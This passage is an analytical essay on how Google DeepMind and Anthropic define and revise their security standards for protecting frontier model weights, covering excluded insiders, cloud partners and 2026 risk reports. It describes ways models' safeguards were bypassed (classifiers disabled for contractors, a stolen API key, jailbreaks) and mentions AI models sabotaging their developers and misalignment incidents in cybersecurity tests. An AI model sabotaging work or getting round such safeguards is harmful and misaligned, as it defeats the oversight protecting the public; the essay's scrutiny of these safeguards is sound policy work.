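Google DeepMind also said in version 2.0 that it was adopting RAND's security principles but not the benchmarks, which list concrete measures. It reasonably expects the measures to change as research advances, but without them outsiders have little to check. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), an assessment of developers' policies, noted that the framework does not specify the measures behind its levels. Later versions offer examples. SL3 "may include" measures that stop anyone from accessing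 the weights alone, and SL4 may add isolation of the weights and stronger data-centre security.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) kept the same security levels but changed the thresholds. The earlier cyber threshold required a model to cut the cost of a serious attack to a tenth or less, and the threshold for accelerating research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Version 3.0 dropped both figures. To reach the new cyber threshold, a model had to add "expected harm at severe scale", and to reach the research threshold, it had to have accelerated progress substantially beyond "historical rates". *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), written by three of the company's leaders, describes the new definitions as sharper and meant to pick out the threats that need the strictest treatment. They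 are also harder to check from outside the company. Because a security recommendation takes effect only when a model reaches the threshold, redefining the threshold can change a model's protection as much as a new level would.

The CBRN threshold also changed, from help to "low-resourced" actors in February to help to "low to medium resourced" ones in September. Better-resourced users are more likely to be able to steal a model, so the change weakened the case for a low security level. Google DeepMind kept SL2 but revised its explanation. It had written that these actors were unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft, and now wrote that they were unlikely to pose one at the level of OC3.

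In April 2026, version 3.1 raised the recommended security level for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation from SL2 to SL2+. These were the only increases since February 2025. SL2+ may add dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks, searches of training data for signs of tampering, and exercises that simulate well-resourced attackers. According to the change log, the purpose is to protect against non-state actors and insiders, but the log has no explanation of what had changed about either group. The text beside the CBRN threshold still has the old reason for a low level: the people helped most are unlikely to steal at the scale of OC3. An update note on the announcement by Flynn and colleagues covers other changes in version 3.1 but not this one.

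One possible reason for the rise is that SL2 does not cover insiders. Another is that Google was already doing some of the extra work. Version 3.1 lists background checks among the additions for SL2+, but elsewhere describes them as part of the company's "baseline controls".

SL2+ also falls short of SL3 because it lacks measures to prevent unilateral access, which Google DeepMind reserves for SL3. A developer at SL2+ may vet and monitor its insiders while some of them can still access the weights alone.

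Google DeepMind now recommends a higher security standard for misuse, but a model can pass without meeting it. Under version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company may accept the risk if it judges the existing security adequate on other grounds, such as matching the security of comparable models, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. "Recommends" would therefore be more accurate than "commits to", the wording the newsletter frontierrisk uses in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

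Over the same period, the company weakened its language about stopping work. In 2024 it wrote that if a model neared a threshold before the protections were ready, it would pause deployment or development, or adopt additional protocols. In February 2025 it wrote that its response plan "may involve" a pause. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 no longer mention a pause, but they still require adequate security before the company further develops a model that has reached a critical threshold.

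### Does the whole field have to act?

Google DeepMind argues that its security recommendations will work only if the entire field adopts them, and will otherwise be "of limited social utility". It applies this caveat to all the recommendations and repeats it with special emphasis for SL4. In its February 2025 announcement, it called security a "collective-action problem".

When several developers have equally dangerous models, better security at only one of them does little to reduce the overall chance of theft. Suppose there are five developers, each with an independent 20% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If one developer cuts its own chance to 2%, the total falls only to about 60%, because thieves can still target the other four. If all five do so, it falls to about 10%. A developer that acts alone also bears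 the whole cost of the added security and may fall behind less careful rivals, which would leave the most advanced weights with developers that protect them less well.

The argument is much weaker for the first developer to reach a threshold. If only one company has a model that can automate AI research, a thief can't get one anywhere else, so the risk depends almost entirely on that company's security. In the example, going from 20% to 2% would then remove nine-tenths of the risk. The SL4 recommendation is meant for a model this advanced, and there may be only one, at least at first.

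Waiting for rivals to agree could also leave a developer's defences unfinished when it reaches the threshold, because strong security, as Google DeepMind acknowledges, will take time to build. A large company that starts early can show that a measure is workable, and perhaps make it cheaper for smaller firms. Some common ground already exists. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, and lists the security of weights among their shared components, although a company can have a policy on weights without aiming for SL4.

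In February 2025 the caveat also applied to Google's own conduct, since its adoption of the framework "may depend" on whether other organisations adopted similar protocols. The September revision removed that sentence but added a rule that security can count as adequate if it matches or exceeds the protection of similar models elsewhere. If every developer used that rule, all of them could keep models that call for SL4 at SL2 by citing one another's security.

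A related change made it easier to lower a recommendation. In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that it might adjust a recommended security level if a model was no more capable than widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". From September, it was enough for comparable public models to have weaker security. This makes sense as a judgement about the additional harm from one more theft, but it also means that one careless developer can lower the recommended security for everyone else, even if its own model is already causing harm.

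### What the Gemini reports disclose

Google DeepMind applies the framework to its Gemini models and publishes the results in model cards and longer safety reports. Under the framework, a model that reaches no threshold poses an acceptable risk whatever level of security protects its weights, so its report need not state a security level. According to the Future of Life Institute, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach the threshold for CBRN weapons.

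Later models have come closer to the critical threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, ConductAtlas' record of the card that Google published in February 2026. Reaching the alert threshold calls for closer analysis and a response plan, but the recommended security level applies only at the critical threshold above it.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* on a newer model. The report finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some parts of the work are becoming automated. That finding suggests that Argon is still below the threshold for SL3. In a review titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi writes that the assessment "cannot rule out various thresholds".

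A finding of "cannot rule out" is hard to apply in a framework whose acceptance rules depend on whether a model has reached a threshold. If Google DeepMind treats a doubtful threshold as reached, Argon's weights should have SL2+ protection for the misuse risks concerned, unless the company relied on one of its exceptions. A reader would need to know which of these applied. The report's chapter on safety and security mitigations has headings for training, safeguards during use, account monitoring, control of the AI and trusted access. None of the headings mentions weight protection or a RAND level, though the text under them might.

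Google DeepMind writes in version 3.1 of its framework that its security "may commonly exceed" the recommended levels and that it tests its infrastructure for weaknesses, but it doesn't say which level its systems meet. Its disclosure policy is chiefly about telling governments when a model has reached a critical threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. A company has good reason to keep the details of its defences secret, since they could help an attacker, but it could publish the level alone without revealing much about its defences.

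## Which thieves Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covered in 2025

Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels to recommend how well developers should protect a model's weights. Anthropic wrote its own standard, ASL-3, which lists the kinds of thieves it is supposed to stop. Anthropic first applied the standard in May 2025, eight days after shortening that list.

The standard is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company first published in September 2023. The policy sets capability thresholds and groups the safeguards a model needs into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2, which covered every Anthropic model before the company first applied ASL-3, requires security that can probably stop "most opportunistic attackers". ASL-3 requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

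### Why Anthropic activated ASL-3

A model reaches the threshold that led to the change when it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic compares what these people could do with full access to the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023, assuming they have funding and up to a year.

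Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some test tasks related to these weapons, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested.

Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May as a precaution, without having concluded that the model had reached the threshold. Its policy requires it to treat a new model as having crossed a threshold unless it can show that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 and could not rule out the danger. It released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2 at the same time. In its announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company said it might remove the new protections from Opus 4 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.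 Anthropic therefore activated ASL-3 because of a possible increase in harm, and it did not report any new evidence about thieves.

ASL-3 has a deployment half and a security half. The deployment half covers people who use the model through Anthropic's services. It relies mainly on classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without the classifiers, so the deployment half depends on the security half to prevent theft.

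### The attackers in and out of scope

The security half covers hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees, with some exceptions. It also covers state-sponsored programmes that attack many targets at once with known techniques. From 14 May 2025, Anthropic left these attackers out:

| Out of scope | Anthropic's reason |
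|---|---|
| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with novel attacks or by compromising an insider | The model should not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build novel attacks on undiscovered software flaws | The same |
| "Sophisticated" insiders, who have access to systems that process the weights or can request it | They are few, and large-scale misuse is more likely to come from users who get around the safeguards |
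| Insiders working for a state | The same |

Anthropic left out states because a government with its own weapons scientists would gain little from a model that helps people with an undergraduate degree, not because states are hard to stop. This reasoning is plausible for weapons. Anthropic also judged that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the next level up, which would apply to a model that substantially helps a state's weapons programme. But a state might want the model for other purposes, and its copy could later leak to the people the ASL-3 threshold is about.

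A company can meet ASL-3 without meeting RAND's similarly named SL3, because SL3 is also meant to stop insiders with access to sensitive systems, roughly the people Anthropic excluded from ASL-3.

Anthropic says it added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. One requires an employee who needs access to the weights to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission soon expires. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic called this control preliminary and expected the limit to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult.

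Anthropic had expected the standard to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security and related tasks, and reported 5.2%. It also described outside audits and simulated attacks, and said it was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and bypasses of them. It did not publish how often the simulated attacks succeeded, so outsiders know much more about which controls exist than about how well they work.

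### The change of 14 May 2025

The exclusion of insiders is in a footnote to the words "internal employees". In version 2.1 of the policy, dated 31 March 2025, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, dated 14 May, it promised controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

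The old wording excluded insiders only if they were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. The new wording excludes those who meet either condition. The new footnote also defines sophistication by access and doesn't mention skill. An engineer with little hacking skill counts as a sophisticated insider if he can request even an hour's access to the systems that process the weights, and a skilled hacker in the sales department counts as a basic insider if she can't get that access.

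| Insider | 31 March 2025 | 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No access to systems that process the weights, and no link to a state | Covered | Covered |
| Has access or can request it, and acts for personal reasons | Covered, as part of "most insider risk" | Excluded |
| Works for a state but is not highly sophisticated | Unclear | Excluded |
| Works for a state and is highly sophisticated | Excluded | Excluded |

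The third case was unclear in March because the footnote seemed to cover it, but the main text already excluded state programmes that compromise insiders to target the company.

Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" in its log of policy updates and gave its reasons in a changelog at the end of the policy. For weapons, its main concern is that large numbers of people could use the model without safeguards. It thinks this is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that reliably defeats the safeguards, than from theft. It also argues that few employees could steal the weights, so those employees add little to the risk.

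The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable on likelihood, since anyone with an account can try to find one. But Anthropic can't recall weights that a thief has put online, whereas it can patch a jailbreak once it finds out about it. A single theft could also give many people the model without its safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic worries about.

The small number of employees is a weaker argument, because a single thief is enough. As an invented example, if 100 people had access and each independently had a 0.1% chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. Anthropic published neither the number of people with access nor an estimate of the chance of theft.

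ASL-3 security also applied to another threshold, a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic gives a different reason for this in the changelog, which is that the danger generally comes from the AI sabotaging work inside the company and does not depend on theft. Google DeepMind takes nearly the opposite view and reserves its highest security recommendations for models that accelerate or automate AI research.

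In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, published the day after the activation, Greenblatt (2025) agrees with Google DeepMind on this point. A less careful or hostile developer that got hold of such a model could use it to speed up its own research. He has some sympathy for modest security at the weapons threshold, and thinks that temporarily lower security for Opus 4 was not a big deal. He mainly objects that the same standard has to last until models reach the next thresholds, by which time they could be far more useful to a thief.

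### Same defences, easier claim

The main claim, that Anthropic is highly protected against most attackers, is worded the same in both versions of the policy. Only the footnote changed, but it affects what the company has to do to make the claim true.

Suppose a company calls its security adequate if every attacker in scope has less than a 10% chance of stealing the weights in a given year. Its estimates (again invented) are 4% for a crime syndicate, 6% for a corporate espionage team, 2% for employees without access and 30% for employees with access. The company fails because of the employees with access. If it declares them out of scope, the highest remaining figure is 6% and it passes without having changed its security. If the four risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 38% both before and after the change in scope.

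A company can have good reason to exclude a group of thieves from its security standard if a theft by that group would do little harm, since the effort of protecting against it may be more useful elsewhere. The company's claim that its security is adequate then depends on the argument for the exclusion as well as on the defences, so readers have to assess both.

The excluded group also has to be separate from the attackers who remain in scope, and Greenblatt doubts that it is. Hackers typically break into an insider's account and use that person's access. In the example, a syndicate that takes over the laptop of an employee with access gains much of that employee's 30% chance, so the 4% estimate for syndicates would be too low. Anthropic's rule that a second person must approve access reduces this problem, since one stolen account should not be enough. But the rule would reduce the danger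 from dishonest employees for the same reason, which makes it harder to see why the company needed the exclusion.

Greenblatt suspects that the timing explains it. Anthropic's policy requires ASL-3 security as soon as the company decides it can't rule out needing it. If the defences it had ready met the new standard but not the old one, it may have breached the policy before 14 May. He also lists innocent explanations. Anthropic may have had temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep, or a late security review may have found a gap that the company covered until it changed the policy. The public documents don't show which explanation is right, because they don't say when Anthropic made its decision about Opus 4 or what its defences were at the time.

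He also points out that the change weakens a check employees could make on the company's security. Those who understand security can ask themselves whether they could steal the weights. Under the March wording, an engineer who could easily do so had evidence that the company was falling short. Since May, the same discovery does not show a breach if the engineer has access to the systems that process the weights.

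Greenblatt credits Anthropic for publishing its changes and the reasons for them, and thinks most other developers have worse policies. An outsider could not have made these criticisms of a company that said only that its security was "robust".

### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

The footnote caused a second dispute in November 2025. Anthropic runs Claude in data centres owned by Amazon and Google, and had just announced a partnership to run it in Microsoft's too. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that these companies could steal Claude's weights.

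Habryka starts from the fact that ASL-3 covers corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for those of Anthropic's partners. Because customers can use Claude in many regions, he infers that copies of the weights sit in many ordinary data centres. He argues that if a senior executive at one of the three companies ordered a theft, the company's team could alter access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine, and so get almost unlimited physical access to a machine that holds the weights. He thinks a competent team could then extract them. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic paper on the measures data centres would need to prevent this, and says most of them are not yet standard practice. He concludes that Anthropic was probably violating its policy.

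Habryka's argument is weakest in its assumptions about the partners' data centres, because he had not seen Anthropic's arrangements with them. He also thought such a theft was unlikely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies has a team capable of it at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that being caught would mean prison for executives and permanent damage to the company. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests despite huge risks. He also argued that the likelihood of a theft doesn't affect whether Anthropic meets its standard, because Anthropic promises in it to protect against a class of attacker, whether or not attackers in that class want to attack.

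Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys its models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partners. His account matches the policy, which requires Anthropic to document how models meet the standard in a partner's environment. The activation report also lists controls that partners must have, including protection against insider threats. Habryka accepted that Anthropic would be meeting its commitment if its partners could not extract the weights even with an executive's backing, but he was sceptical of an assurance without evidence.

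According to Habryka, Clinton then wrote that the May change, which excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard, addressed Habryka's concerns. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, made the same argument in the public thread. On this reading, an "insider" can work for another company, so the partner's executives would be sophisticated insiders and the standard would not cover a theft they ordered.

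Habryka called this an extreme stretch of the word "insiders", which he and everyone he had asked took to mean people who work at Anthropic. Karnofsky cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that he thought supported his reading. A search of RAND's 2024 study, also posted in the thread, showed that the study nearly always mentions employees when it discusses insiders, but one passage gives them only as an example.

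The number of people excluded depends heavily on the definition. Habryka estimated that the broad reading covers 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers he had asked expected 50 to 100. At the invented rate of 0.1% per person used earlier, 2,500 people would give a 92% chance of at least one theft a year. That rate is certainly too high for people who can enter a data centre but could not copy the weights, so the estimated risk depends on what "access" means.

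Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He expected that most of the people excluded worked at Anthropic. Habryka pointed out that the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which a data-centre manager plainly has, rather than authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky conceded that he had been thinking of authorised access and that, even after asking around, he did not know why the policy used the other wording.

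Under this narrower definition, much of Habryka's original argument applied again. The attackers Karnofsky now counted as in scope included partner employees who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he said the decision was not his and he did not know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners. Habryka thought Anthropic was unlikely to be that well protected.

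The remaining question was a factual one about hardware. Another commenter pointed out that Amazon designed its servers so that none of its staff can read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. Habryka replied that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long history of breaking such protections. Neither could show how well the machines that run Claude would resist a determined team from the company that owns them.

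Karnofsky also defended the standard on the grounds that security against "most opportunistic attackers" was enough to contain the threat from individual terrorists and small groups, his main worry at this level of ability. But this is almost exactly what the policy requires for ASL-2. If he is right, the public promise of ASL-3 was stronger than the danger required, and the protection could fall short of the promise without adding much risk. Habryka had long thought the company's security commitments unrealistically aggressive, and he agreed that declining to defend against large American competitors was a reasonable choice. He objected that readers of the policy could not tell that Anthropic had made that choice.

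Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise this part of the policy, and concluded that such detailed commitments were probably a mistake. Habryka most wanted the policy to explicitly exempt the major cloud providers. His next choice was a different word for the excluded group or, at the least, a clear definition of "insider". These changes would make it clearer to readers which thieves the standard leaves out, without making the weights harder to steal.

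## How Anthropic's 2026 Risk Reports rate and re-rate theft

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, three months after the dispute over cloud providers. Earlier versions had defined ASL-3 partly by listing the controls the company had to have. Under the new version, the company publishes Risk Reports in which it describes its protections and judges how much risk remains. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also dates from February. It keeps ASL-3 as the name for a set of aims but drops the lists of controls, which the company had found "overly rigid".

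The report covers every Anthropic model, including those that only the company's own staff use, and rates four kinds of catastrophic risk:

| Risk | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI model sabotages the organisation that uses it | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research speeds up technical progress dangerously | Very low |
| People with few resources make a known chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
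| Better-resourced teams make a novel chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic includes weight theft in the third rating instead of rating it separately, because it treats theft as one way someone could get help with a known weapon.

### Two routes among eight

In February, Anthropic's most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6, and classifiers blocked its help with such weapons. Anthropic therefore asked how an individual or small group could get persistent help from the model anyway. It listed eight routes, which it calls threat variants:

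| Variant | Route to the model's help | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A publicly known universal jailbreak | The most likely route, but such jailbreaks are "rare" |
| 2 | A jailbreak the weapon-maker finds alone | "Plausible", but testers find few that work well |
| 3 | A jailbreak from someone else, for example on the black market | "Unlikely" |
| 4 | The account of a trusted customer who is exempt from the classifiers | "Unlikely, though not implausible" |
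| 5 | The weapon-maker steals the weights | "Very challenging for the majority of attackers" |
| 6 | Someone else steals the weights and spreads an unguarded copy | "Unlikely as well" |
| 7 | Redacted | Redacted |
| 8 | Harmless-looking questions that add up to real help | "Unlikely" |

For variant 5, Anthropic describes how hard the theft would be, not how likely it is. A theft that is very hard for each attacker can still be fairly likely if many try. The phrase "the majority of attackers" also leaves out the minority who might find it easier. Anthropic indicates the likelihood of variant 5 only by ranking it, with all the others, below public jailbreaks.

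Variant 6 covers the case where one person steals the weights and another makes the weapon. Google DeepMind leaves this case out when it argues for a low security level. Anthropic sees two obstacles. The thief has to get the weights, and then make the model widely available without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down.

The first obstacle is smaller than it seems, because the thief could be a state or an engineer with access to the weights, and Anthropic doesn't claim to stop either. The second obstacle depends on how the copy spreads. Anthropic could ask a hosting company to take down a website that runs the model, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Anthropic partly redacted the footnote to the sentence about shutting the model down, so it may have an answer that it keeps private.

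A stolen copy would also be more useful to a weapon-maker than most jailbreaks. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and it is somewhat reassured that many jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. But a thief would have the full model indefinitely. The low ratings for variants 5 and 6 therefore depend on theft being hard.

### What makes the weights hard to steal

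Anthropic sorts the ways to reach the weights into six categories:

- breaking into employees' devices
- attacking through suppliers
- physical attacks
- compromising cloud infrastructure
- gaining more access rights than an account should have
- getting the data out

None of the six is specifically about recruiting staff, although RAND's experts thought a crime syndicate's bribes would probably work at an average technology company. Anthropic claims to stop crime syndicates but not employees with access to the weights, so it is unclear whether the claim covers a syndicate that bribes such an employee.

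The report lists ten "notable" controls:

| Control | How it hinders a thief |
|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Copying several terabytes takes longer and is easier to notice |
| Two-person approval | One person or one stolen account can't open access to the weights |
| Approved software only | Employees' devices refuse to run unknown programs |
| Hardware security keys | A fake login page can't capture everything needed to log in |
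| Authorised devices | Only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems holding the weights |
| Storage restrictions | The cloud systems block copies to storage outside the protected area |
| Short sessions | Powerful cloud accounts have to log in again every hour |
| Separated networks | A break-in on a less sensitive system doesn't lead straight to the weights |
| Central monitoring | Software flags unusual patterns in the company's logs |
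| Approved network locations | Stolen credentials don't work from the thief's own network |

Some of these controls strengthen one another. For example, if outgoing data were limited to one megabyte a second, a thief with a stolen one-hour session could copy at most 3.6 gigabytes before the session expired, less than half a percent of a one-terabyte model. This limit is hypothetical, and Anthropic does not publish its actual one.

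Five of the ten controls (approved software, hardware keys, authorised devices, short sessions and approved locations) mainly protect against stolen credentials and infected devices. An employee who logs in normally from the office gets past all five. To stop that employee, the company relies mostly on approval by a second person, limits on copying, and monitoring.

Anthropic says it has "attempted to broadly align" its programme with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, which are general standards for security and AI management. Its description of the ten controls doesn't include a RAND level or results from simulated attacks.

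### From eight routes to "very low but not negligible"

Anthropic reaches its overall rating by argument rather than calculation. It first sets aside its less capable models, which it thinks would add little catastrophic risk even if a weapon-maker had full access to them. For the more capable models, it focuses mostly on public jailbreaks, which it considers the most likely route, and explains why each of the other routes is less likely. It concludes that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk is "very low but not negligible".

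The risks from several unlikely routes can add up. If each of the seven less likely routes had an independent 1% chance of being open to a weapon-maker in a given year, the chance that at least one was open would be about 6.8%. Most people who used an open route would still fail to make a weapon, so the final risk could well be very low. But the report doesn't show how much each route contributes, so theft could account for a tenth of the total or most of it.

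Anthropic is more specific about jailbreaks than about theft. In 2025, it predicted that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February it knew of none in more than six months, although it had fixed privately reported ones more slowly than it had hoped. It gives no equivalent figure for theft, so it is hard to say what would prove that rating wrong, short of a known theft.

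The evidence on harm is also uncertain. In one trial, people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. The ratio of 2.53 is below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, and every plan contained critical failures. Anthropic didn't repeat the trial with Opus 4.6, the model a thief would most have wanted in February. Opus 4.6 scored 0.91 on one of the company's automated virology tasks, above the threshold of 0.8. Anthropic acknowledges that such scores are weak evidence of how much the model would help in a real project lasting months.

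In the report, Anthropic also compares its practice with its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that help people with basic technical training make known weapons, it recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft", and it judges that it meets this recommendation. The recommendation is close to the old promise of ASL-2, and to Karnofsky's argument that such protection is enough at this level of ability. It is weaker than Anthropic's aim for its own ASL-3 models, which is still to protect them against most attackers.

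### Marginal and absolute risk

Anthropic rates each risk in two ways. Marginal risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. For known weapons, the company rates both as "very low but not negligible".

The two kinds of risk can differ considerably for theft, because the chance of at least one theft grows with the number of developers, and a weapon-maker could use a leaked copy from any of them. The same label can cover both risks only if it is broad or both figures are very small.

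Anthropic's marginal risk can fall while the danger to everyone else rises. If several rivals build equally capable models and guard them badly, a theft from Anthropic adds less risk, because thieves could get something similar elsewhere. A company that reported only marginal risk could therefore lower its rating because its rivals had become more careless. Absolute risk avoids this problem because it is assessed as if rivals were exactly as careful as the company itself, so it doesn't measure the actual danger in an industry where some developers are less careful.

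### Theft in the August report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-focused commentary, describes an appendix on weights that covers the same kinds of attackers as in February and lists the same ten controls. Neither this commentary nor The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) mentions any change in the wording of variants 5 and 6.

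Anthropic's reason for excluding states has changed more. In May 2025, it excluded them because its model should not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. In February 2026, it wrote that stopping them and sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that no frontier developer could stop such attackers. The claim about other developers is plausible, since RAND also doubted in 2024 that anyone could stop the strongest states. But Anthropic has limited knowledge of its rivals' defences, and the claim makes its own position look better.

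According to the commentary, Anthropic also expects the threat to grow for three reasons. First, new data centres are opening at several providers, some with weaker security than others, which gives thieves more places to attack. Second, models and the attackers who use them are improving faster than defences. Third, as developers check customers more closely and make distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

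These reasons affect different parts of a likelihood rating. More data centres and more capable attackers make an attempt more likely to succeed, while the closing of other routes makes an attempt more likely. A good defence against distillation can therefore increase the risk of theft, because a company in China that can no longer distil Claude cheaply has more reason to want its weights.

The potential harm from a theft has also increased since February. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation, has the same weights as the publicly available Claude Fable 5, but Fable 5 has classifiers that block more requests. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5. A thief might also take the weights of Model 2, an unreleased Anthropic system that *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

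However, the security commentary says that GLM 5.3, an openly available model, is as capable as Mythos 5. If so, stealing Mythos 5 would add little to what anyone can already download. This is one person's opinion, with no test results given to support it.

The August report also weakens the original reason for excluding states. According to The Next Web, Anthropic now thinks its models may significantly help the kinds of teams that could develop novel weapons. The February report had described these teams as moderately resourced and mentioned evidence of secret weapons programmes. Such teams are more likely than a lone amateur to have a state behind them. Anthropic's models remain below its threshold for novel weapons, but the company has changed that threshold from being able to "significantly help" such teams to being able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. thezvi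 finds substitution reasonable as a main scenario but worries about ignoring other ways a model could help.

The wording for theft may have stayed the same. "Very challenging for the majority of attackers" would remain true even if a growing minority found theft feasible, or if the same few attackers tried much more often.

### The correction to February's rating

The February rating for known weapons turned out to be wrong for a reason unrelated to theft. Anthropic pays outside vendors to supply people who talk to its models and judge the answers. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with ASL-3 safeguards, until April 2026, none of these conversations passed through the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

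A software setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the log of what the classifiers would have flagged, so no one reviewing the logs could see that anything was missing. Vendors chose the people who tested the model with harmful requests, and Anthropic admits that many vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated weapon-makers it worries about. It thinks such a person could probably have got one of these testing jobs before April 2026.

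In its February report, Anthropic had counted the people exempt from the classifiers, including up to 10,000 users at a life sciences company, a few hundred others, and government staff with security clearances. It did not count the 50,000 contractors. The report also described regular tests to confirm that the classifiers blocked the same prompts everywhere, but the tests covered only Anthropic's own service and two cloud platforms. The company later wrote that it had not considered the contractors' platforms "as a risk surface".

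After finding the gap, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search the contractors' messages for harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 of the deliberate attempts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

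Anthropic concludes that the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. Large-scale misuse is unlikely, given the review. But people averaged roughly 2,700 exchanges each, far more than the dozens Anthropic thinks a weapon-maker would need, and someone could have spread them over many short conversations. Anthropic makes a similar point elsewhere in the August report when it argues for keeping customers' data for 30 days because dangerous projects may be visible only across many requests.

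Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low", although nothing had become more dangerous between the two ratings. The gap already existed when Anthropic wrote "very low", and Anthropic closed it before writing "low". Someone who saw only the two labels would think the danger had grown, when the danger from this gap had fallen.

While the gap lasted, someone trying to build a weapon had little reason to steal the weights, because a job with a vendor offered weeks of access to the model without its main filter. Now that this route is closed, theft is relatively more attractive, just as it becomes when developers make distillation harder.

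The correction also casts doubt on the method behind the theft rating. Anthropic had listed the routes it could think of and explained why each was unlikely, but its public list omitted the contractors. thezvi similarly objects to the eight pathways in Anthropic's misalignment assessment, arguing that dealing with every danger on a list is weak evidence about dangers that aren't on it. Anthropic draws much the same lesson, writing that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It was referring to safeguards against misuse, but a security control can also have a forgotten exception. An unlisted copy of the weights, or a server not covered by the limit on outgoing data, could also go unnoticed.

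The correction explains only part of the reported rise in risk. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with the misalignment rating, which also rose from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Neither change came from new evidence about weight theft.

### The stolen API key

In April 2026, Anthropic received an outside tip. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, and had used it to run models outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks the contractors could access Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The Next Web reports that Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. The contractors did not take any model weights,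 access customer data or breach the company's core networks.

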